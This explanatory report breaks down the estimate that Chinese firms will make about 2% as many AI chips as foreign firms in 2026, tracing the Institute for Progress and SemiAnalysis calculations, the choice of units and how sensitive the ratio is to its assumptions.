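# The estimate that China makes about 2% as many AI chips as the rest of the world in 2026

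## The claim and how AI chips are counted

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the world's supply, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the great majority of the chips they design. China has its own designers, led by the telecommunications and electronics company Huawei, but its factories make far fewer chips. *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (Tobin, 2026), published in The New York Times on 14 February 2026, reported that Chinese companies would probably produce only "2 percent as many A.I. chips as foreign firms" in 2026. It attributed the estimate to Tim Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

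Fist also said that companies outside China would make 70 times as much memory chip capacity in 2026 as Chinese companies. Tobin compared both figures with the more than $150 billion that the Chinese government has spent on its push for home-made advanced chips, which began more than a decade ago. NPR (2025) put the spending higher, at more than $200 billion. The state's third national chip fund alone provided 344 billion renminbi ($47.1 billion), according to Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry?* Tobin does not itemise the $150 billion, so the difference from NPR's total may come from what each includes.

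The article reports that at a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Chinese AI executives agreed that one of their companies could soon lead the world, but that a shortage of fast chips was holding them back. In the full text, which World Trade Scanner reprinted as *US Restrictions on China Inhibit Advanced Chip Production*, experts and people in the industry say that the manufacturer Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) struggles with volume and that its chips are prone to defects. Huawei had said that it needed almost two more years to match Nvidia's current products. But in September 2026 it brought its Ascend 960DT chip forward to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, for the state newspaper Global Times. On Huawei's published roadmap, however,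 the Ascend 960 is the first of its chips to outperform Nvidia's H200, a product of 2024, according to McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### How an AI chip is made

The research organisation Epoch AI describes a finished AI chip as a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model and its data, and exchange them with the logic die over thousands of tiny wires. Packaging joins the logic die and the HBM on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers add computing power by putting several in one package. Nvidia's B300, the flagship of its Blackwell generation, has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable chip of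 2025, also has two logic dies.

People use the word "chip" for both the die and the package, so it is easy to miscount by a factor of two. Nvidia announced one of its server racks in 2025 as the NVL144, based on the number of dies, and in 2026 renamed it the NVL72, based on the number of packages. Similarly, each 910C contains two logic dies, so a million good dies are enough for half a million chips.

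HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked to fit far more capacity in the same space, which is difficult to do. The leading makers of memory chips are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron of the United States also produces HBM. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began 2026 with very little HBM output, although it was already making a cheaper and slower kind of memory in quantity. The difference between HBM and other memory matters for Fist's second ratio, because Tobin's sentence is about memory storage capacity in general, whereas the 70-fold gap in Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) is for HBM alone.

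How many usable chips come out of a factory depends heavily on yield, the share of dies or packages that work. Defects fall fairly evenly over a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints its dies, so a large die is more likely to catch one. With D defects per unit of area and a die of area A, the yield is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

In an example from Epoch AI, a factory that gets 70% good dies when making a phone processor of 137 square millimetres would get about 12% with a die of 800 square millimetres. The logic dies of the 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, and those of its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, about 400. At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller. More of the small dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer produces over three times as many good ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the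 die to improve yield, even though this reduced performance.

Actual yields are much less certain than the formula. The Institute for Progress cites reports of 5% to 20% yields for Ascend chips and considers 60% to 80% likely for Nvidia's Blackwells. Packaging has its own yield, and each failure at that stage wastes the good dies and memory in the package.

The division of labour in making AI chips is broadly similar in China and elsewhere. Outside China, Nvidia designs chips, TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging, and SK Hynix and Samsung supply the HBM. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line, SMIC makes the logic dies, and CXMT is the main domestic source of HBM. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips and compete with Huawei for HBM. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that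 TSMC fits with the process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation.

China's AI chip supply chain has relied on foreign parts. When analysts took apart a Huawei Ascend 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei illicitly obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through 2024 and stockpiled Korean memory before the United States restricted it. In October 2025, the institute said that China might not yet have made Ascend chips domestically in volume. Estimates of "Chinese production" therefore depend heavily on whether they include chips assembled from these foreign parts, especially for 2025.

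### The export controls

US export controls account for much of the gap. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which cut the company off from American technology and equipment, and extended restrictions to the whole Chinese semiconductor industry three years later. The rules of October 2022 banned the export to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a product of 2020. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) redefined which chips are controlled and broadened the rules. McGuire notes that the controls also bar Chinese firms from having TSMC make advanced AI chips for them, and since December 2024 they have covered HBM. For chipmaking tools, the chief obstacle is lithography, the printing of circuits onto wafers.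 The Dutch company ASML is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China, so SMIC has to print its finest patterns in repeated passes on older ones, some of which were still on sale to most Chinese buyers in October 2025. Washington loosened the chip controls in December 2025, when President Trump allowed exports of the H200, but Chinese companies had not bought any by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

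### Total processing performance and equivalents

A 910C and a B300 are each one chip, but they do very different amounts of work, so analysts convert them into a common unit before adding them up. Many start from total processing performance (TPP), the measure the US government uses to decide which chips to control.

TPP depends on number formats. A chip can use 16, 8 or 4 bits for each number in a calculation, and the corresponding formats go by the names FP16, FP8 and FP4. With fewer bits the chip runs faster and makes larger rounding errors. To put chips with different formats on one scale, the government multiplies speed by bits:

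TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's B300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second at FP4, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, cannot calculate in FP4. It performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at FP8, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, a fifth of the B300's, so it counts as 0.2 "B300-equivalents". The Institute for Progress uses this rate to convert 275,000 910Cs into 55,000 B300-equivalents. All three chips are far above the legal limit for export to China, which is a TPP of 1,600 for chips with densely packed computing power.

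The Times article's phrase "2 percent as many A.I. chips" literally means a ratio of numbers of chips, but the institute's published estimate is a ratio of computing power. The institute expected Huawei's 2026 output to be 1–2% of US production, with every chip converted to B300-equivalents. Feith, in an analysis that the Hudson Institute published, cites the estimate as a share of computing capacity. Fist's 2% is very probably the same estimate, and if so, "as many" is a loose rendering of it. If China made only 910Cs and everyone else made only B300s, for example, Chinese factories producing 2% as much computing power as foreign ones would be making 10% as many chips.

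TPP has its own weakness, explained in a second Institute for Progress report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Multiplying by bits treats one operation at FP8 as worth exactly two at FP4. But the B300 runs three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, so its TPP is higher when measured at FP4, and developers benefit from the difference only on work that tolerates 4-bit arithmetic. At the end of 2025, little of the work at leading AI companies did. Industry experts told the institute that no company was yet using FP4 to speed up training in a way that drew on the B300's extra capacity. One can instead compare all chips at 8 bits. The table makes both comparisons, using the institute's figures for the first three chips and Epoch AI's for the Ascend 950.

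| Chip | TPP | B300-equivalents by TPP | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | B300-equivalents at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 1.00 | 4,500 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 0.26 | 1,979 | 0.44 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 0.20 | about 1,500 | 0.33 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 0.22 |

A B300 equals about 3.8 H100s by TPP, but only about 2.3 at FP8. Converting one author's total in H100-equivalents at another author's rate therefore produces a large error. A million H100-equivalents is 264,000 B300-equivalents by TPP and 440,000 at FP8.

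The Chinese share also depends on the unit. A 910C is worth about 0.76 H100-equivalents by either method, since neither it nor the H100 has an FP4 mode to raise its score. Only the B300's value changes. If China made only 910Cs and the rest of the world made only B300s, a Chinese output of 2% by TPP would be 3.3% at FP8. The institute's October report estimated that the United States would have 31 times as much newly made computing power as China in 2026, assuming no exports and no smuggling. The December report dropped TPP, which changed the estimate to between 21 times at FP8 and 49 times with full use of FP4.

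Smaller discrepancies can also cause errors. Epoch AI lists the B300's FP4 speed as 13,500 trillion operations per second instead of 15,000, which would lower the chip's TPP to 54,000. Epoch AI also describes its H100-equivalents as a measure of total processing power, but calculates them by dividing FP8 speeds. For the 910C, which does not support FP8 natively, it compares FP16 speeds.

All of these units leave out memory. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the logic die, more often limits how fast a finished model writes its answers. A B300 has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and Huawei's 910C has 3.2, so by bandwidth a 910C is worth 0.4 of a B300, twice its value by TPP. As McGuire points out, the Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the chip it succeeds. But the 950DT, the version with the faster memory, has a bandwidth of 4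 terabytes per second, half that of a B300.

### Production, shipments and available compute

Fist's estimate is about production, meaning the chips that factories finish in a year. Which chips count toward a given year therefore depends on how long they take to make. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to completing the chip, so a wafer that SMIC starts in September 2026 adds to the output of 2027.

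Shipments are the chips that sellers deliver to customers in a year. They can exceed production when a company sells from stock, and fall below it when finished chips are stored in a warehouse. Shipments to buyers in China also differ from Chinese production because they may include chips from foreign sellers.

Developers care about available compute, meaning all the computing power they can use, whatever its source or age. Chips stay useful for years. The Institute for Progress found that recent generations were used to train leading models for about four years on average. This is why the Carnegie Endowment (2025) emphasizes a country's installed base. The largest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and a company needs more to serve its customers and run experiments. OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024 on research.

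Chinese developers have access to much more computing power than domestic chip production provides. They own Nvidia chips bought before the US export controls and during periods when Washington allowed sales of weaker versions. They also rent chips through cloud services. As of December 2025, US rules let Chinese companies use American chips this way, though not own them. Stock-exchange filings examined by Tobin show that the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and Minimax both spend far more on cloud computing than they earn in revenue. Smuggling adds more chips, but the number is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The Institute for Progress calculates that if all of them were H100s, they had as much computing power as 37,000 B300s, or about 185,000 Ascend 910Cs.

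## The Institute for Progress calculation behind the 2% figure

Tobin reports Fist's estimate without explaining how Fist reached it. Four months earlier, Fist had published a calculation of what seems to be the same ratio in the October 2025 report on Blackwell chips for the Institute for Progress, which he wrote with Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan and Tao Burga. They expected Huawei's 2026 output to be 1–2% of American output, and foreign production of HBM to be 70 times China's. The Times article also gives the ratio of 70. This is better evidence of a shared source than the 2% figure, which many calculations could produce, because the ratio depends on two particular forecasts by two research firms. Fist very probably took both figures from the October work, but this is an inference, and by February he may have had newer numbers that the institute had not published.

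### Output outside China

The Institute for Progress estimated the number of foreign AI chips from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year ran from February 2025 to January 2026, so it nearly matches calendar year 2025. In the first half of that fiscal year, Nvidia took in $90.8 billion, of which $68 billion came from computing products for data centres. Analysts expected $206.6 billion for the full year. At the same proportion, $154.7 billion of that would come from data-centre computing products.

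To turn dollars into chips, the institute needed a price and a product mix. According to reports, 80% of the chips that Nvidia sold in 2025 were Blackwells, and most of the rest were H100s. For the Blackwells the institute averaged three models, the B100, B200 and B300, which gave a typical chip with a TPP of 42,667 and a price of $45,796. On these assumptions Nvidia sold 2.97 million Blackwells, for about $136 billion, and 743,000 H100s. Dividing by the B300's TPP of 60,000 puts both on one scale:

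Blackwells: 2.97 million × 42,667 ÷ 60,000 = 2.11 million

H100s: 743,000 × 15,800 ÷ 60,000 = 0.20 million

The total is 2.31 million B300-equivalents for 2025.

The institute had no 2026 revenue to work from yet, so it used the installed stock, meaning all the Nvidia computing power already in place. It put this stock at 1.02 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2024 and added 2025 output to get 3.34 million at the end of 2025. It then assumed the stock would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, to 7.68 million, and took the increase of 4.34 million as its estimate of Nvidia's 2026 production. The appendix links to Epoch AI's Nvidia chip production data at this step, so the starting stock and the growth rate probably both come from there.

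Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel also design AI chips. The institute brought them in through a bottleneck that they share with Nvidia, a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. Virtually all American AI chips go through it, and they take up virtually all of its capacity. Nvidia's share of that capacity in 2025 was 63%. If the other companies get as much TPP out of each unit of packaging as Nvidia does, then Nvidia's output is also 63% of the total. For 2025 this gives 2.31 ÷ 0.63 = 3.67 million B300-equivalents. With the same share in 2026, the whole forecast fits in one line, where S is the stock at the end of 2025, g its growth during 2026 and p Nvidia's share of packaging:

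output in 2026 = (g − 1) × S ÷ p = 1.3 × 3.34 million ÷ 0.63 = 6.89 million

The institute's figure for American production covers "US AI chips", meaning chips that American companies design, wherever they are made. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and has begun to make some Blackwells in Arizona. Fist's comparison in the Times uses "foreign firms", a slightly larger group. If American designs fill nearly all of TSMC's packaging lines, designers from third countries can add very little, so substituting one group for the other barely changes the ratio. The total also includes any chips that American companies make for Chinese customers, so it measures foreign firms' production rather than the supply to foreign developers.

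### Output in China

The Institute for Progress relied on five outside estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the US Department of Commerce. Converted to B300-equivalents by TPP, the estimates ranged from 40,000 to 146,000, or 1–4% of American output that year.

Only two of the sources had a figure for 2026, and they disagreed about whether Huawei's output would rise or fall. SemiAnalysis, which had the highest estimate for 2025, expected it to fall from the equivalent of 146,000 B300s in 2025 to 62,000 in 2026 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, mainly in memory. Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000. At five Ascend 910Cs per B300, the two forecasts for 2026 are equivalent to 310,000 and 800,000 910Cs.

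To cover China's other designers, the institute used Bernstein's assessment that in 2025 they had together supplied half as much computing power as Huawei. It averaged the two Huawei forecasts and added half:

(62,000 + 160,000) ÷ 2 × 1.5 = 167,000 B300-equivalents

Dividing these figures by 6.89 million gives 0.9% for Huawei using the SemiAnalysis forecast, 2.3% for Huawei using Bloomberg's, and 2.4% for all Chinese companies using the average. The institute's published "1–2%" is the two Huawei percentages, rounded. Fist spoke to the Times about Chinese companies in general, so 2.4% is the closer match for his figure, but he could equally have quoted the top of the published range. The news aggregator Techmeme, summarising Tobin, changed the comparison to 2% of global AI chips. This makes little difference, because two chips for every hundred foreign ones is 1.96% of the world total.

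The institute used the same inputs for its better-known claim that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. It assumed that American customers would receive 75% of the 6.89 million, or 5.17 million, and that customers in allied countries would receive the rest. The American share is 31 times China's 167,000. The ratio for production alone is 41.

It is also uncertain how much of the Chinese total would be made in China. The forecasts are generally based on models of factory capacity, not on evidence of finished domestic chips. Through 2024, Huawei had obtained enough dies from TSMC for 290,000 B300-equivalents, more than either forecast for 2026. Chinese-made memory was even scarcer. SemiAnalysis put CXMT's HBM output for 2025 at 40,000 stacks. Each 910C needs eight, so this was enough for 5,000 chips, or 1,000 B300-equivalents. Even the lowest estimate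 of Huawei's production that year was 40,000 B300-equivalents, so nearly all the memory in those chips must have come from abroad.

### Computing power, not a number of chips

The 2% figure compares computing power, and the ratio is much higher when counted in chips. If China made only 910Cs, its 167,000 B300-equivalents would be 835,000 chips. The 3.71 million chips that the Institute for Progress attributes to Nvidia in 2025 averaged 0.62 of a B300 each. At that average, the foreign total of 6.89 million B300-equivalents would be about 11 million chips, and if every foreign chip were a B300, it would be 6.89 million chips. China would then be making between 7.5% and 12% as many AI chips as the rest of the world.

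A literal count would come out at 2% only if companies outside China made about 42 million AI chips in 2026, and nothing in the institute's work suggests a number that large. Anyone who took the Times's wording literally might see production of 800,000 Ascend chips in 2026 as proof that the forecast had failed, even though one of the forecast's two sources predicted exactly that number.

### The 70-fold gap in memory

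Fist's second figure has a shorter derivation. The market research firm TrendForce expected world shipments of HBM to reach 30 billion gigabits in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2.2 million stacks. The Institute for Progress assumed that each stack would consist of 12 memory dies and hold 24 gigabytes. With 8 bits to the byte:

CXMT: 2.2 million × 24 × 8 = 0.42 billion gigabits

all other makers: 30 − 0.42 = 29.58 billion gigabits

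ratio: 29.58 ÷ 0.42 = 70

The institute describes this as an American advantage, but the 29.58 billion covers every maker outside China, including SK Hynix and Samsung, so the Times's "foreign" is more accurate here. The gap is smaller in ordinary memory, which the calculation leaves out. During the shortage of early 2026, even American PC companies were looking to CXMT for standard modules, according to the institute's later report, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026).

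The figure of 70 also assumes that CXMT would increase its HBM output 55-fold in one year. By the institute's numbers, the ratio was about 3,090 in 2025. If CXMT made half of the expected stacks in 2026, the ratio would be 141. If it made all of them with 8 dies instead of 12, each would hold 16 gigabytes and the ratio would be 106. The calculation includes capacity but not speed, which slightly favours China because CXMT was planning to make HBM3, while Nvidia's Blackwells use the faster HBM3e.

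Fist's two figures are hard to reconcile. CXMT's 2.2 million stacks would be enough for 275,000 910Cs, or 0.8% of foreign output. The 167,000 behind the 2.4% would need 6.7 million stacks. Both can be true only if about two thirds of the memory comes from elsewhere, such as stockpiles of Korean HBM, smuggling or other Chinese makers, or if the new chips need less HBM than the 910C. SemiAnalysis's 62,000 is close to what CXMT alone could support, while Bloomberg's 160,000 is nearly three times what CXMT could support.

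### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The figure of 111,000 for Huawei is the average of two forecasts that are far apart, and neither source supports it. If the institute's allowance for other designers is right, China makes 93,000 B300-equivalents under SemiAnalysis's forecast, or 1.3% of the rest of the world's production, and 240,000 under Bloomberg's, or 3.5%.

The allowance is doubtful when memory limits production. Bernstein's proportion is for 2025, when Chinese companies could still draw on foreign HBM. When they share a small domestic supply, any stack that goes to Cambricon or Alibaba is unavailable to Huawei. Adding half to a forecast that already uses up CXMT's output therefore probably counts some memory twice.

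The estimate of foreign output depends most on the assumed growth rate, because output in 2026 is calculated as the difference between the stock of chips at the start and end of the year. Raising the growth factor by 0.1 adds 334,000 B300-equivalents to Nvidia's output and about 8% to the foreign total. The Institute for Progress used a factor of 2.3, although its own figures show that the stock grew 3.3-fold in 2025. If it had used 3.3 for 2026 as well, foreign output would have been 12.1 million B300-equivalents and China's ratio 1.4%. With a factor of 2, the ratio would have been 3.2%.

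Nvidia's order book suggests that 2.3 was too low. According to IFP, Nvidia reported in October 2025 that it expected a backlog of $500 billion in Blackwell chips and their successors, the Rubins, for 2025 and 2026 together. Even after subtracting all of the $136 billion that IFP assigned to Blackwells in 2025, $364 billion is left for 2026, or 2.7 times the 2025 figure. IFP's calculation has Nvidia's output of computing power growing 1.9-fold. But the backlog is a more reliable measure of demand than of output, because orders can slip into the following year, and in early 2026 TSMC and the memory makers had more requests than they could fill.

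Extrapolating from Nvidia to the rest of the industry introduces errors in both directions. By March 2026 Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of TSMC's packaging capacity for the year, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) describes as more than half of the total. If Nvidia's share were 55% instead of 63%, the same Nvidia output would imply a foreign total of 7.9 million and a Chinese ratio of 2.1%. But the calculation also assumes that other companies get as much TPP as Nvidia from a unit of packaging. This overstates their TPP, because the B300 owes its high TPP to FP4, and IFP noted in December 2025 that Google's and Amazon's chips do not support 4-bit training. If the non-Nvidia chips matched the B300 at 8 bits but gained no TPP at 4 bits, the foreign total would fall to 5.9 million and the ratio would rise to 2.8%.

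The October calculation slightly overstated the 2025 base by treating all of Nvidia's older chips as H100s. In December the institute estimated that 460,000 of the older chips made in 2025 were H20s, a version for China with less than a sixth of the H100's speed, and only 160,000 were H100s or H200s. Using these numbers in the October calculation lowers Nvidia's 2025 output by about 6% and raises the final ratio from 2.4% to 2.5%.

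The table uses TPP throughout and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Foreign output (million B300-equivalents) | Chinese output (B300-equivalents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | 6.89 | 167,000 | 2.4% |
| SemiAnalysis forecast, plus half for other designers | 6.89 | 93,000 | 1.3% |
| Bloomberg forecast, plus half for other designers | 6.89 | 240,000 | 3.5% |
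| Only CXMT's HBM available, all used in 910Cs | 6.89 | 55,000 | 0.8% |
| Nvidia's installed stock doubles in 2026 | 5.30 | 167,000 | 3.2% |
| Nvidia's installed stock grows 3.3-fold | 12.1 | 167,000 | 1.4% |
| Nvidia has 55% of packaging | 7.89 | 167,000 | 2.1% |
| Non-Nvidia chips gain nothing from 4 bits | 5.87 | 167,000 | 2.8% |

Changing two assumptions at once widens the range. Combining the SemiAnalysis forecast with 3.3-fold growth gives 0.8%, and combining Bloomberg's with a doubling gives 4.5%. In every case China makes less than 5% as much computing power as foreign companies, a conclusion that is much more certain than the precise figure of 2%.

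The institute also compared the factories that make logic dies. In 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced dies, adjusted for the number of transistors each process fits on a square millimetre. If yields were 12.5% in China and 60% elsewhere, they could make 170 to 180 times as many working dies, which alone would put Chinese output at about 0.6% of foreign output. But the same factories make processors for phones and computers, and China may devote a different share of its capacity to AI. The yields are also rough, since 12.5% is the midpoint between reports of 5% and 20%, and the breakdown of TSMC's capacity that the institute used for the transistor adjustment adds up to 107%. The comparison makes a Chinese share of 10% or 20% hard to believe, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 3%.

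### What the ratio becomes in other number formats

The institute's December figures of 21 times at FP8 and 49 times with full use of FP4 make it possible to restate the 2.4%. Those multiples compare what American customers would receive, again 75% of output, with what China would make. To get back to production, one divides 0.75 by the multiple:

by TPP: 0.75 ÷ 31 = 2.4%

at FP8: 0.75 ÷ 21 = 3.6%

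with full use of FP4: 0.75 ÷ 49 = 1.5%

The choice of format changes the answer by more than a factor of two, even if the number of chips produced stays the same.

The December range follows almost exactly from the October totals. The Institute for Progress gives the B300's FP8 speed as 4,500 trillion operations per second in some places and rounds it to 5,000 in others. Using 5,000, a 910C counts as 0.3 of a B300, and China's 835,000 chips come to about 250,000 B300-equivalents. The American share of 5.17 million is 20.6 times that.

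For the upper end, the institute assumed that 70% of American output could use 4-bit arithmetic: Nvidia's 63%, plus 7 points for Google, whose chips handle 4-bit whole numbers when running a finished model but not when training one. FP4 triples the speed of those chips and leaves the rest unchanged. This multiplies American computing power by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4, and 20.6 × 2.4 is 49.4. China's computing power stays the same because the institute assumed that Huawei's chips could not calculate in 4 bits.

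This close match suggests that the institute converted the Chinese total to FP8 but left the American total at 6.89 million, which it had calculated using TPP. If so, 3.6% is probably too high. A B200 has two thirds of a B300's TPP but is just as fast at FP8, so any B200s in the American total should count for more at FP8. With the mix of chips that the institute assumed for 2025, Nvidia's output is about 28% larger at FP8 than by TPP. The same correction in 2026 would lower 3.6% to 2.8%. The actual correction depends on how many of the chips made in 2026 are B200s, and would be smaller if Nvidia made mostly B300s.

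The right format to compare depends on how developers use the chips. The FP8 figure was more realistic for training at the end of 2025, because FP4 was not yet speeding up training. As more work moves to 4 bits, the effective gap widens toward the FP4 figure, even if both countries' factories keep producing the same chips at the same rate.

### Later figures from the institute

In its December report, the Institute for Progress repeated the forecast of 1–2% for 2026 but expected China's bottlenecks to last only if the United States and its allies maintained and strengthened their controls on chipmaking equipment. By June 2026 that had not happened, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who told a Senate committee that Chinese companies were still buying enormous volumes of equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. However, equipment that arrived in 2026 could add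 little to that year's output, because a chip takes five months to make.

In March 2026, six weeks after the Times article, IFP published an estimate that implies a lower number. It said one million H200s would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so a million of them are 264,000 B300-equivalents by TPP. A quarter of that is 66,000, or 1.0% of the 6.89 million in the October report. The 66,000 does not depend on the choice of format, since neither the H200 nor the 910C has an FP4 mode. If IFP had still been using 167,000 for China, the million H200s would have been only 1.6 times Chinese output. IFP does not show how it calculated "about four", but SemiAnalysis's forecast of 62,000 would give 4.3, which suggests that IFP had switched to the lower of its two sources or was counting only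 Huawei.

IFP does not seem to have published a revised version of the full calculation. The list of Fist's publications on its website had nothing newer than the March report when it was archived in June 2026. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that month, still cited the October figures of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

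## The SemiAnalysis count from memory and logic dies

The lower of the two forecasts behind the 2% figure, 62,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026, came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, explained the firm's reasoning in September 2025. They count the parts that go into Ascend chips, subtract the defective ones, and let the scarcest part set the number of finished chips. A 910C takes two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, so:

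finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

The scarcer part limits how many chips Huawei can make, and Patel and colleagues thought that part was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs and the rest presumably 910Bs, an older model with one logic die. They thought Huawei could have made 1,175,000 with enough HBM. For 2026 they expected at most about 300,000 910Cs if China had to rely on its own HBM, and over 5 million if HBM were no constraint. Five million 910Cs equal a million B300s, or about 15% of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected from foreign production, while 300,000 equal 0.9%.

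### Logic dies from SMIC

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips (7-nanometre class and better) at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. Because a chip takes about five months to make, most dies in 2026's chips come from wafers that SMIC started between August 2025 and July 2026. So 45,000 is a better guide to 2026 output than 60,000.

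SemiAnalysis's baseline gives Ascend at most 20,000 wafers a month. It says this is enough for "millions" of dies per month, but it must mean per year. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million, including defective ones.

Estimates differ on how many of those dies work. The Institute for Progress cites a yield of 5% to 20%, a range that comes from two reports with very different figures. SemiAnalysis must have assumed a higher yield, because Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC would print 58 million dies a year, so it would need a yield of about 35% to get at least 20 million good ones. Patel and colleagues describe the yields they assumed as conservative and lower than those of TSMC, Intel or Samsung.

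The dispute matters less for the number of finished chips than it seems to. The table shows how many of SMIC's 45,000 wafers a month Huawei would need to match two possible supplies of HBM, if it made only 910Cs. The smaller supply, 2.2 million stacks, is the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 that the institute used. The larger is an estimate by Erich Grunewald, who has forecast how much computing power China would acquire that year.

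| Yield of logic dies | Good dies per wafer | Share of SMIC's capacity needed for 2.2 million HBM stacks | Share needed for 7 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 25% | 81% |
| 12.5% | 10 | 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 16 | 6% | 20% |
| 35% | 28 | 4% | 12% |

With 2.2 million HBM stacks, memory runs out before logic dies at any of these yields, as long as SMIC gives Ascend a quarter of its advanced wafers. With 7 million stacks and a yield of 5%, SMIC would have to give up most of its other advanced business to use them all, and logic dies would probably become the limit. The claim that HBM is the bottleneck therefore depends partly on HBM supply being very small.

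SMIC has other customers for those wafers. In 2025 it devoted a fairly small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend, because phone processors, with their smaller dies, were better business. Patel and colleagues argued that Huawei could cut back on phone chips without much harm to China, since Xiaomi and Oppo were still buying theirs from TSMC. But Huawei kept making them. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart its Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950's logic dies use the same process.

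Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a process several generations old. SMIC needs repeated printing passes to reach that density, which makes N+3 more expensive and less mature than N6. The Kirin's appearance in shops shows that SMIC can sell small N+3 dies, of about 140 square millimetres, but it is weak evidence about the yield of a 400-square-millimetre Ascend die.

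Several reports from 2026 also contradict the forecast that SMIC would cease to be a bottleneck. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. In June, TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) listed advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging as severely constrained. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC had used 93.7% of its capacity in the latest quarter. However, that rate covers the whole company, which mostly makes older kinds of chips, so the advanced lines may have been more or less full.

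These reports and the SemiAnalysis forecast can both be right if Huawei gets priority for logic dies, because smaller designers could then be short of them while Huawei is limited by memory. Huawei also sells one version of the 950 that probably has no HBM, and each of these chips uses logic dies without reducing demand for them elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expected extra logic capacity from factories that it believes Huawei owns, and cited reporting that they could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. That had not happened by August 2026, since James still describes SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry.

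### HBM from CXMT

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. At eight to a chip, that gives the lower end of their range:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 910Cs

The upper end, 300,000, takes 2.4 million stacks. Neither figure allows for packaging losses, unless SemiAnalysis had already deducted them from the stack count.

By SemiAnalysis's estimate, CXMT could process more than 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month in 2025, and less than half of that capacity would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its lines. To make HBM, a factory has to etch vertical connections through each memory die, thin the dies, then stack and bond them, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of working, a stack of eight has a 66% chance and a stack of twelve has a 54% chance.

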